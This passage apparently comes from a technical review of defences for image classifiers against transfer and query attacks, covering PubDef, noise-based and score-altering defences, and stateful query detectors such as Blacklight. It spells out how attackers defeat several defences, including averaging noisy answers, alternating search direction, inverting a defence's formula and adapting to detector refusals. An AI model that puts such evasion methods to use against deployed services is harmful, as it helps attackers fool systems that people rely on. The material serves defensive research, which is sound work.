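The reasoning is that a service can stop white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret and hinder query attacks by limiting or monitoring queries, but neither measure stops someone who prepares an image on a downloaded model and submits it once. *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), a summary by the same group, concedes that this attacker is weaker than the usual ones, but argues that the attack needs the fewest resources and so is likely to be the most common.

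### A game with four attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues treat transfer attacks as a game. The attacker picks a surrogate and an attack method, the defender picks a model, and the defender's payoff is the resulting accuracy. In the simplest version, the attacker has four surrogates and uses only PGD. The defender trains four models, each on clean images and the adversarial examples from one surrogate.

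A smaller invented example shows how such a game works out:

| | Specialist against A | Specialist against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95% | 45% |
| Attack B | 45% | 95% |

If the defender always uses the first specialist, the attacker can choose attack B and reduce accuracy to 45%. If the defender instead picks a specialist at random for each image, with equal chances, accuracy is 70% whichever attack is used. When the attacker also chooses at random, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is the equilibrium. For the measured four-by-four matrix, the equilibrium accuracy is 73.0%.

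Choosing at random among specialists limits the defender, because each image goes to only one of them and it is often the wrong one. A single network can learn to resist all four attacks at once. It minimises

L(θ, x, y) + π₁L(θ, x₁, y) + π₂L(θ, x₂, y) + π₃L(θ, x₃, y) + π₄L(θ, x₄, y)

where xᵢ is the version of the image altered on surrogate i, and the weights π add up to 1. With all four weights at 1/4, accuracy against the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. An attacker who knew these figures would choose the second attack and still leave the defender 17 points above the equilibrium of the simple game.

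The theorem that guarantees an equilibrium in the simple game does not apply when the defender can choose any network weights, and there is no known efficient way to find an equilibrium. PubDef is a good strategy, but it is not guaranteed to be the best.

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the altered images don't depend on the network being trained, so the defender can compute them once and reuse them. By the designers' formula, 200 passes through the data, the number they used for CIFAR-10, take about as long as 56 passes of adversarial training. Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea in 2017, called ensemble adversarial training, which trains one network partly on examples transferred from several fixed networks.

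### One surrogate from each type of training

Training against every public model would be slow, so the defender needs a small set that represents the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a surrogate was trained matters most. They use one from each of four types:

- ordinary training,
- adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget,
- adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget,
- training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur.

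They begin with the most robust public model of each defended type and any ordinary one. If another model of the same type produces more damaging attacks, they swap it in. On CIFAR-10 they needed no swaps. Each training step then uses PGD examples from one of the four models, chosen at random. More elaborate schemes, such as concentrating on the attack that currently does the most damage, changed the final accuracy by less than 3 points.

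### 24 public models and 11 attacks

The test attacks paired 24 public models, half of them ordinary, with 11 attack methods, giving 264 pairs (one would not run on CIFAR-10). The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives accuracy under the pair that lowered it the most.

| Defence | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same design | 85.3 | 68.8 |
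| DVERGE | 88.6 | 33.4 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| TRS | 90.7 | 30.1 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1 | 49.9 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |

PubDef lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy, which is within sampling error on 10,000 images, and beat adversarial training by almost 20 points under attack. Both ensembles did far worse than their papers suggest. One likely reason is that half the surrogates here were defended, whereas DVERGE's main transfer test used only undefended ones.

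Comparing PubDef with Frozen TRS helps explain PubDef's lead. Sitawarin and colleagues built Frozen TRS by applying the TRS penalties between one new network and a set of fixed public models, so it is also designed to differ from the models an attacker would use. It still finished 39 points behind PubDef. Training on the attacks themselves evidently works much better than pushing the gradients apart to stop the attacks from transferring.

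The comparison with adversarial training is fair for a network of that size without extra data, but larger networks have since done better. The RobustBench leader has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack run on its own weights. Transferred attacks would probably reduce its accuracy less than AutoAttack does, so PubDef's lead over this model against them is likely to be under 15 points. This estimate assumes that PubDef was tested with the same perturbation budget of 8/255, because its paper does not give a figure.

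PubDef lost almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it lost more on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 76.2%, against 81.5% for an undefended network, and its accuracy under the worst attack was 50.8%. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 78.6%, against 80.4% for an undefended network, and its accuracy under the worst attack was 63.0%. PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures on both datasets.

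### How far the protection reaches

PubDef trained on only four of the 264 pairs of surrogate and attack method, and its lowest accuracy on those four was 90.3%. This minimum did not fall when only the surrogate or only the attack method was new, but it fell 1.7 points to 88.6% when both were new. On ImageNet, the loss was 7.6 points.

The result is less general than it sounds, because every new surrogate belonged to one of the four types used in training. The designers also trained versions with one type missing:

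| Type left out of training | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| Corruption | 94.9 | 56.9 |

Each time, the most damaging attack came from a model of the missing type. Part of the loss came from training on three surrogates instead of four. When Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the missing model with a second one of another type, the loss shrank, especially for the corruption type, but the pattern remained. Without the ℓ2 or the corruption type, PubDef fell below the adversarially trained network's 68.8%. If someone published a model trained in a fifth way, attacks from it could do similar damage until the defender retrained.

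The choice of surrogate models also matters. Picking one at random from each type gave 77.3% on average, and picking four at random regardless of type gave 62.9%. Adding surrogates to the standard four, up to all 24, raised accuracy under attack by about 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

PubDef's designers suggest that training on four attacks prepares a network for so many others because transferred perturbations occupy only a few dimensions. Perturbations from different ℓ2-trained surrogates had an average cosine of 0.24, and about 15 directions accounted for 90% of their variation. But each type of defended surrogate supplied only 44 perturbations per image, which can't span more than 44 directions. Among ordinary surrogates the average cosine was only 0.04, yet PubDef resisted their attacks too, so low dimensionality can be at most part of the explanation.

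### What the definition of the attacker excludes

White-box PGD lowers PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so adversarial examples exist within the budget for essentially every test image. PubDef works only as long as attackers don't find them using their surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this and say PubDef is meant for services that can keep their weights secret. They advise against relying on it in products that ship the model to users, who could extract the weights. PubDef is also weaker than adversarial training against query attacks unless the service adds a separate defence, such as noise.

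Private surrogates are a harder objection, because secrecy doesn't prevent them. The designers accept that a determined attacker with enough money could collect images, have people or the target model label them, and train a surrogate. They exclude such attackers because the effort would often cost more than the attack would earn. That assumption is plausible for a specialised task with secret data but artificial for CIFAR-10, because anyone can download the training images, and Mahmood and colleagues had already attacked nine defences with surrogates trained on the targets' outputs.

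A privately trained ordinary network would probably resemble the twelve ordinary ones whose transfer attacks PubDef withstood. A surrogate that resembles PubDef is a greater danger, and an attacker could build one by following the published method with the same public models. A separately trained copy of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues was a much better surrogate for that network than an ordinary one was. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found something similar among purifiers. Several resisted ordinary PGD, but examples built on one purifier transferred to others of the same family.

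The ban on fine-tuning also rules out LGV, a published attack that trains a finished model a little further. LGV needs training images, but it uses less computing power than training a network from scratch.

Even within the rules, 88.6% may be too high. It is the accuracy under the single pair that lowered accuracy the most across the whole test set, and an attacker who can try several pairs on each image could do better. The paper allows "one or more" submissions, but the figure better fits the conference slides for *PubDef*, which describe an attacker who queries the target only once.

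### Newer attacks and successors

Under the rules, an attacker may also combine several public models. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles, each with one surrogate of every type, and ran all 11 attack methods on them. PubDef kept at least 91.7% accuracy, so these attacks were weaker than the best single-model attack. The researchers left more sophisticated combinations to future work.

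In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Bo Yang, Hengwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw a different random set of four models at every step from a pool of 20 public ones. Each step takes the same compute as with four fixed models, but the perturbation has to work on many more models. With momentum, a budget of 16/255 and ImageNet targets, this raised the average success rate from 72.6% to 88.4%. Using all 20 models at every step reached 93.2% with five times the compute.

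Their targets included a network trained with ensemble adversarial training, the forerunner of PubDef, and the attack's success rate on it rose from 78.3% to 93.6%. PubDef might do much better, because that network uses an older method and the perturbation budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. Nobody seems to have published a test of PubDef against this attack, or against attacks from a surrogate trained by PubDef's own method.

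*Learning from Peers* (2025) continues the ensemble approach but gives each member its own optimiser, on the grounds that a shared one creates conflicts between members. In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) train a single network to guess at random on ordinary images and to answer correctly when a fixed pattern, the trigger, is added. The service adds the trigger to every input. Removing the trigger would quickly raise the loss, but perturbations made on a surrogate trained without it have no particular tendency to remove it. Yu, Xia and colleagues report that a stronger trigger gives more protection but slightly lowers clean accuracy.

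*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to PubDef in spirit. It leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. Training uses attacks from ten classifier architectures and switches between them so that successive batches come from dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.37%, compared with 95.82% without the defence. Accuracy under transfer attacks at 8/255 stayed between 94.2% and 95.4%.

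These figures look better than PubDef's, but they come from a much easier test. All the surrogates were ordinary networks, and the adversarially trained network in the same comparison lost at most 3.6 points to their attacks, compared with 16.5 for the one in the PubDef test. Liu and colleagues did not include PubDef in their comparison.

MAPE also does worse against attacks built on a vision transformer; the ten networks used to train its denoiser were all convolutional. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and between 64% and 66% under the transformer attacks, even though these attacks did less damage to the undefended classifier than attacks from convolutional surrogates did.

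## Can a model blunt query attacks by altering its answers?

A score-based attack makes a change to the image and keeps it if it reduces the margin between the score for the correct class, such as "cat", and the highest score among the other classes. A service can slow the attack without retraining its classifier by altering the scores it returns, which makes these comparisons unreliable. The adversarial examples still exist, so this does not protect against an attacker who finds them another way, such as by transfer.

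Some defences alter a model's answers by adding noise to the image before classification, some add noise inside the network, and others change the scores just before the service returns them.

### Noise on the input

Random Noise Defense adds fresh noise to every image it receives and classifies the noisy copy. Instead of the scores for x, the user gets the scores for

x + ν·v

where v is a list of 3,072 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and ν sets the size of the noise. At ν = 0.01, a colour value typically moves by about 2.5 of its 255 steps. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even small noise stops most of them at almost no cost in accuracy.

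Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out what the protection depends on. An attack such as NES compares the margin at x with the margin at x + μu, a small distance away. With the defence, it compares two noisy values instead:

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

Their upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the ratio ν/μ, the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's probe. The bound grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)², so it is 5.8 times as high when the two are equal as when there is no noise. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower bound on the number of queries, not an upper one.

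The attacker can respond with a larger probe. When the noise and the probe were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no images. But larger probes estimate the gradient less accurately. On ImageNet, raising the probe size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The defender can't raise ν freely either, because the noise also lowers accuracy for ordinary users. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) tested a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121 with 95% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 94% at ν = 0.02, 82% at 0.05, 65% at 0.07 and 36% at 0.1. Qin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the network on noisy images first, so that it tolerates more noise. They also added noise to an adversarially trained network, which raised its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1 points.

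### Noise inside the network and on the scores

Random self-ensemble had already added noise inside the network. Randomized Feature Defense (2024) adds a small amount of noise to the output of a late layer and reports that the second-to-last layer works well. The right amount of noise varies a lot between networks. Dashtbani and colleagues settled on 0.35 for a VGG-16 and 2.5 for a ResNet-18.

Boundary Defense (2022) adds noise to the logits. If each logit gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the difference between two logits has a standard deviation of about 1.4. An image's label then almost never changes if its top logit leads by 5, but if the lead is 1, the second-highest logit overtakes it about 24% of the time. Few CIFAR-10 images are that close to a boundary, and the ResNet-18 lost only 0.44 points of clean accuracy.

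### How averaging undoes noise

An attacker who gets a different answer each time can send the same image repeatedly and take the mean. Suppose a change to the image lowers the margin by 0.01, and the noise in each reported margin has a standard deviation of 0.05. After n queries on the old image and n on the new one, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.05 · √(2/n)

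For the true difference to be two standard errors, √(2/n) must equal 0.1, so n = 200. One such comparison takes 400 queries, and a budget of 10,000 pays for 25 of them. A less cautious attacker can make many more:

| Queries on each image | Chance of the right decision | Comparisons in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 67% | 500 |
| 50 | 84% | 100 |
| 200 | 98% | 25 |

Even single queries identify real improvements better than random guessing. Standard Square Attack can't make full use of this because it stores the lowest margin seen so far and never measures it again. One reading that is low by chance can make the attack reject many real improvements.

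When the defense adds noise to the input, an attacker who averages the answers to repeated queries estimates the mean margin over noisy copies of the image, which differs from the margin of the image itself. The difference hardly matters to the attacker, because the defended service classifies noisy copies.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, leave the image and the network alone and change only the scores. Their defence, AAA, works on the margin between the two highest logits. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, for example 6, and reverses the trend inside each one. In the linear version, a true margin l becomes

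reported margin = 2a − l

where a is the midpoint of the interval that contains l. Between 0 and 6 the midpoint is 3. As a cat image's true margin falls from 5 to 4 to 2, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2 to 4, and an attacker would discard both improvements. The reported margin stays positive, so the label is still "cat". AAA then adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to match this margin while keeping the top confidence score realistic.

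A CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 kept 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence in the comparison, kept 67.44%.

An attacker who suspects the linear version can simply keep the changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues therefore added a sine version:

reported margin = l − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(l − a)/τ))

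With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, a true margin of 4.5 is reported as 0.3, and a true margin of 1.5 is reported as 5.7. As the true margin drops from 6 to 0, the reported margin falls, rises and falls again, so neither rule works over the whole range.

Alternating between the two rules does work. Fu and colleagues published such an attack in February 2026, and Dashtbani and colleagues published nearly the same one, the Pendulum attack, in July. The attacker lowers the reported margin until several attempts in a row fail, then raises it until that fails too, and keeps switching. Dashtbani and colleagues added this to Square Attack and tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255. Against the sine version, switching after ten failures raised the success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, up from 115.

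### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed their own defence to mislead an attacker in both directions. It also uses intervals of length τ. If b is the lower end of the interval that contains the true margin l, the reported margin is one of two values:

high branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(l − b)

low branch: b + hτ − h(l − b)

Fixed narrow bands of l alternate between the branches. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the values are:

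| True margin | High branch | Low branch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose the attack reaches an image on the low branch, and the service reports its true margin of 4 as 0.6. Every better image in the same interval gets a higher number on either branch, so the attack stalls. If it looks for higher numbers instead, it soon reaches the high branch, where a higher number means a worse image.

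Fu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet only, with a budget of 12.75/255 and 2,500 queries. A WideResNet-50 kept 72.3% accuracy under standard Square Attack and 71.9% when the attacker switched direction. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end, was the most effective tactic and lowered accuracy to 60.9%. In the same tests, the lowest accuracy was 36.8% for the sine version of AAA and 53.1% for the better of two levels of input noise.

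A proof also shows that a standard attack on a random version of the defence almost never succeeds, even with unlimited queries, if no single step changes the margin much. Square Attack changes whole blocks of the image at once, which may be why it still fooled the network on more than a quarter of the images.

The formula has a weakness that none of the four tested tactics exploits. The two branches do not overlap. Between 0 and 6, the low branch gives values up to 1.8 and the high branch gives values from 1.8 upwards. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which branch an answer came from and solve for the true margin, so the defence depends on keeping both numbers secret. For example, a reported 0.6 can only mean a true margin of (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4.

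Fu and colleagues advise against choosing the branch at random, because an attacker could then repeat a query until both values appear and use the higher one, which always falls as the attacker's image improves. They say this takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, which strengthens their warning.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by one random number, m, and draw a new one for each query:

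z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b

Because m is positive, the order of the classes never changes and clean accuracy stays the same. The confidence scores can change a lot, since the ratio between any two probabilities is raised to the power m. Suppose a network gives a cat image 0.80 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The true margin is 0.68, but the service reports a margin of about 0.27 with m = 0.5 and about 0.95 with m = 2. Swings of that size hide a change of 0.01 in the true margin.

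They mainly tested two ranges for m, 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. In the wider range, more than 99% of draws are above 10, which pushes the top probability close to 1 on most images. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, confirms this. On a ResNet-18 that misclassifies 4.47% of the test images, it rose from 2.7 to 4.5 points, the same as if the network had reported 100% confidence on every image.

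With the wider range, the probabilities contain little more than the label. A service could get much the same protection by returning no scores, but none of the 2026 papers on these defences includes that option in its comparisons.

Returning the scaled logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume, creates a different problem, because the scaling factor m cancels out of any ratio of logit differences. The DLR loss in AutoAttack is such a ratio, so an attacker could track it with one query per step. They tested averaging but not an attack that uses the DLR loss.

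### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues published a defence in October 2026 that uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores. If f is the true margin and f̃ the margin that the attacker sees, the defence looks for altered probabilities ỹ that solve

minimise ∇ₓf · ∇ₓf̃, subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

where ŷ is the original list of probabilities. The smaller the product, the less the attacker gains by following the visible margin. The limit ξ, set to 0.5, is meant to keep the scores useful. If the search changes the top label, the defence swaps the two probabilities back, so clean accuracy is unaffected. The gradients add about 15% to the time per image, and the same image always gets the same answer.

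This defence changes the scores more than the others do. On ImageNet, it changed the probabilities by an average total of 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 average is above the nominal limit.

Javeri and colleagues explain the protection by the angle between the gradients of the visible margin and the true margin. For a very small random step, the chance that the two margins move in opposite directions is that angle divided by 180°. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. But 28° makes only about 16% of decisions wrong, and an attacker who followed the misleading gradient would still make 88% of the normal progress per step. This effect seems too small to explain the protection they measured. Square Attack takes large steps, so the gradient at one point may be the wrong thing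 to measure. Javeri and colleagues say that the angles do not establish the cause.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table combines two sets of tests on ResNet-18 networks, each with 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 12.75/255. The results for 10,000 queries come from Dashtbani and colleagues, and those for 1,000 queries come from Javeri and colleagues. The first column gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, and the other columns give attack success rates in per cent.

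| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square, 10,000 | SignHunter, 10,000 | Square, 1,000 | SignHunter, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.8 | 89.8 | 73.7 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.4 | 79.0 | 60.3 | – | – |
| Feature noise | 0.6 | 70.9 | 45.1 | – | – |
| Boundary Defense | 0.4 | 66.2 | 43.1 | 64.1 | 38.8 |
| AAA (sine) | 0.1 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
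| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.9 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 21.1 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1 | 17.9 | – | – |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | – | – | 30.7 | 14.5 |

Input noise gives the weakest protection and reduces accuracy the most. Noise at 0.02 lowered the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 3.95 points but that of a VGG-16 by only 0.51, so the loss depends on the network.

The ResNet-18 has 95.53% clean accuracy without a defence. With random scaling over the wider range, Square Attack has a 43.1% success rate, which corresponds to about 54% robust accuracy. That figure may be too favourable, because when Dashtbani and colleagues ran the same attack on all 10,000 test images, it succeeded on 53.0%, which leaves about 45% robust accuracy. The 10-point gap between the success rates is too large to be sampling error on 1,000 images.

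Attacks succeed least often against gradient confusion, but Javeri and colleagues compared it with random scaling over the narrower range, which defends less well against Square Attack.

Successful attacks often needed very few queries. When Square Attack succeeded against gradient confusion, it took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 against the undefended network. Most of these successes probably came from the attack's opening stripes and first large squares, which can fool a network by luck even if its scores are misleading.

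### Fixed rules or random ones?

Dashtbani and colleagues take the success of the Pendulum attack as evidence that a defense should randomize its answers. AAA always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker can exploit the pattern. Javeri and colleagues reply that an attacker can average out random changes but not a fixed bias. The two papers share an author, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh.

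The random defences lost much of their effect when Dashtbani and colleagues had Square Attack average several answers at each step. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 12.75/255.

| Defence | 1 answer | 10 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0 | 74.2 | 94.9 | 84.9 |
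| Feature noise | 58.9 | 71.6 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| Boundary Defense | 56.5 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 74.1 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3 | 42.5 | 75.7 | 73.2 |

Attacks in the first two columns are allowed 1,000 steps, so they use up to 1,000 and 10,000 queries respectively. The paper gives no total limit for the last two. Random scaling was the best defense throughout, but the attack success rate against its wider range still rose from 36.3% to 75.7%. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could remove the randomness, but argue that needing more queries is a form of protection.

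Javeri and colleagues ran adaptive tests only on ImageNet, with a vision transformer. They set averaging to ten answers per step and the Pendulum attack to ten failures. Averaging succeeded on 36.19% of images against random scaling, and the Pendulum attack succeeded on 40.53% against AAA. The better of the two succeeded on 30.12% against gradient confusion. However, standard Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.83% against gradient confusion on the same network, so the adaptive attacks were no improvement, and gradient confusion's lead over random scaling is only about 2 points. The 1,000-query limit also weakens averaging, since ten answers per step leave about 100 steps.

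Both criticisms hold for the defences they are aimed at. But switching direction isn't always an easy way to exploit a fixed rule, and it barely affected the Dashed Line Defense. An attacker does better when the rule can be inverted, which seems possible for both the Dashed Line Defense and random scaling of logits. Gradient confusion is harder to invert because its answers depend on the hidden weights. Nobody seems to have published an attack designed for it, or any adaptive test of it on CIFAR-10.

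### Why label-only attacks get through

AAA, random scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all keep the predicted label. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS use only that label, so they get the same answers with or without the defence. An attacker who finds the scores unhelpful can switch to one of these attacks.

These defences can therefore make an attack take more queries, but they can't make a network more robust than it is to label-only attacks. An ordinary network has very little robustness to such attacks. In tests by Dou and colleagues, the label-only attack RayS fooled an undefended network on nearly every image.

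Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both say that label-only attacks are outside the scope of their defences. Chen et al. also exclude query attacks guided by a surrogate model because these need training data, but CIFAR-10's training data is public.

### Noise only where the classifier is unsure

Input noise can change the label, so it can disrupt label-only attacks, but strong noise costs too much clean accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues apply it only when the classifier is unsure:

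if the top confidence score for x is below a threshold t, classify x with noise; otherwise classify x as usual

A label-only attack has to search along the boundary between two classes, where the top two scores are equal and so neither can exceed 50%. Ordinary images are usually far from any boundary, and about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly had a confidence above 90%.

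They tested the idea with PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump adapted to noisy answers. They allowed it 20,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the usual one. The last column gives accuracy under attack on 100 images that the undefended network classified correctly.

| Noise | Applied to | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PopSkipJump (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 | 47 |
| 0.02 | Every image | 94 | 53 |
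| 0.02 | Confidence below 97% | 94 | 62 |
| 0.05 | Every image | 82 | 71 |
| 0.05 | Confidence below 97% | 87 | 64 |
| 0.05 | Confidence below 80% | 94 | 59 |

Restricting noise of 0.05 to images the model classified with less than 80% confidence recovered 12 of the 13 points of lost clean accuracy. That gain is well established because it comes from the full test set. The effect on robustness is much less certain because it was measured on 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

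The rule also works with other defences. With JPEG compression on every image, the network had 92% clean accuracy and kept 73% accuracy under SurFree, a label-only attack that relies on consistent answers. Compressing only images below 97% confidence raised accuracy under SurFree to 83% and left clean accuracy unchanged. This result probably overstates the protection. JPEG compression failed completely against NATTACK in tests by Dong and colleagues, so SurFree may be hindered by the abrupt change where compression switches on.

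The defence never triggers on an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so transfer attacks may get past it. It also did much worse than adversarial training against PopSkipJump. At about 91% clean accuracy, an adversarially trained network kept 83% accuracy under attack, while the selective defence, using random cropping instead of noise, kept 43%.

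## Can a service detect query attacks by remembering past queries?

Defences that alter scores or reject single inputs handle each query on its own. A service that stores past queries can also look for an attack in progress. A query attack on one photograph may send thousands of slightly different versions of it, which ordinary users rarely do. Stateful detection relies on this difference, so it can't catch a transfer attack that submits only one finished image.

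### Distance to the nearest stored queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built what they believed was the first detector of this kind and tested it on CIFAR-10. It keeps a separate history for each user account and checks every new image as follows:

1. Encode the image. A small neural network turns its 3,072 colour values into a list of 256 numbers.
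2. Find the 50 stored encodings closest to the new one, by ℓ2 distance, and average the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, flag the query, clear the history and ban the account.

Comparing raw pixels would be easy to evade, because brightening a picture or shifting it slightly changes thousands of values. The encoder therefore learns to ignore such changes. Its training minimises

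‖e₁ − e₂‖₂² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖₂²)

where e₁ and e₂ encode an image and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ encode two different images. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes different images apart until their squared distance reaches 10.

The threshold sets the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues chose it so that if one user sent all 50,000 training images in random order, 50 of them (0.1%) would trigger an alarm. A higher threshold would catch attackers who space their queries further apart, but it would also flag more ordinary images. Even 0.1% may be too high when a user loses their account after one alarm, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

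The tests used targeted attacks that received only labels, with perturbations of up to 12.75/255. Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries per image on average and triggered 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries, which is the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 stored neighbours. An attacker would therefore have used up about 288 accounts to make one adversarial example. The most effective disguise was a second network that changed each query's pixels a lot without changing its label. With this disguise, NES triggered 97 alarms on average, or 12 when the detector compared raw pixels instead of encodings, while Boundary Attack still triggered 240.

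### Blacklight's fingerprints

Banning accounts does little against someone who can create them in bulk, and comparing each query with every stored encoding gets slower as the history grows. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, addressed both problems. Their detector keeps one store for all accounts and refuses flagged queries instead of banning anyone. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works like this:

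1. Sort the colour values into bins 50 steps wide, so that 112 and 128 count as the same value.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbours, which gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 runs.
3. Hash each run together with a secret number. A hash function turns data into a short code. Identical runs get identical codes, but nobody can practically work back from a code to the run.
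4. Keep the 50 highest codes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if more than 25 of its codes also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier image.

When one colour value moves to a different bin, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change. Near-identical images therefore share most of their codes, while unrelated images share almost none.

The fingerprint consists of 50 codes of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes, about three times as much as a 2019 encoding stored at two bytes per number. It saves time because the service can look up the codes in a table instead of measuring the distance to every stored image. Li and colleagues measured a few milliseconds per query with 100,000 stored fingerprints, and the time hardly grew as more were stored. Comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million others took 23 minutes.

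### Detection on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against both detectors, using 100 images per attack and up to 100,000 queries per image. ECO is a score-based attack that doesn't estimate gradients. The success rates are for an attacker who continues after every alarm.

| Attack | 2019 detector: queries to first alarm | Queries flagged | Attack success | Blacklight: queries to first alarm | Queries flagged | Attack success |
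|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (scores) | 52 | 1.8% | 97% | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| NES (labels) | 52 | 1.3% | 85% | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 54 | 1.0% | 82% | 28 | 68.8% | 0% |
| ECO | 53 | 1.8% | 78% | 2 | 99.6% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 52 | 1.7% | 100% | 6 | 96.4% | 0% |

Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Requiring 15 matching codes instead of 25 raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74%.

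The comparison puts the 2019 detector at a disadvantage. Because it clears the history after each alarm, it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. Each alarm was meant to make the attacker lose an account, but the success rates in the table are calculated as if accounts were free.

Blacklight also has to clear its store from time to time, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next clearing, but the fastest attack would then have taken 1,092 days.

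### Attackers who learn from refusals

Li and colleagues also tried disguising queries with noise, rotation and other alterations, and Blacklight still detected every attack that succeeded. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested attackers who adapt to the detector's behaviour, which those disguises did not do. Each refusal shows that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so an attacker can learn roughly how different queries need to be to avoid refusal and still make progress.

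They adapted six attacks and tested them against several detectors, including Blacklight and PIHA, which hashes an image's visual appearance. The detectors stayed on throughout the tests. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 images per attack, a limit of 100,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (12.75/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks). SurFree searches for a closer boundary without estimating a gradient. The table gives success rates as percentages.

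| Attack | Blacklight, standard attack | Blacklight, adapted attack | PIHA, standard attack | PIHA, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0 | 99 | 0 | 83 |
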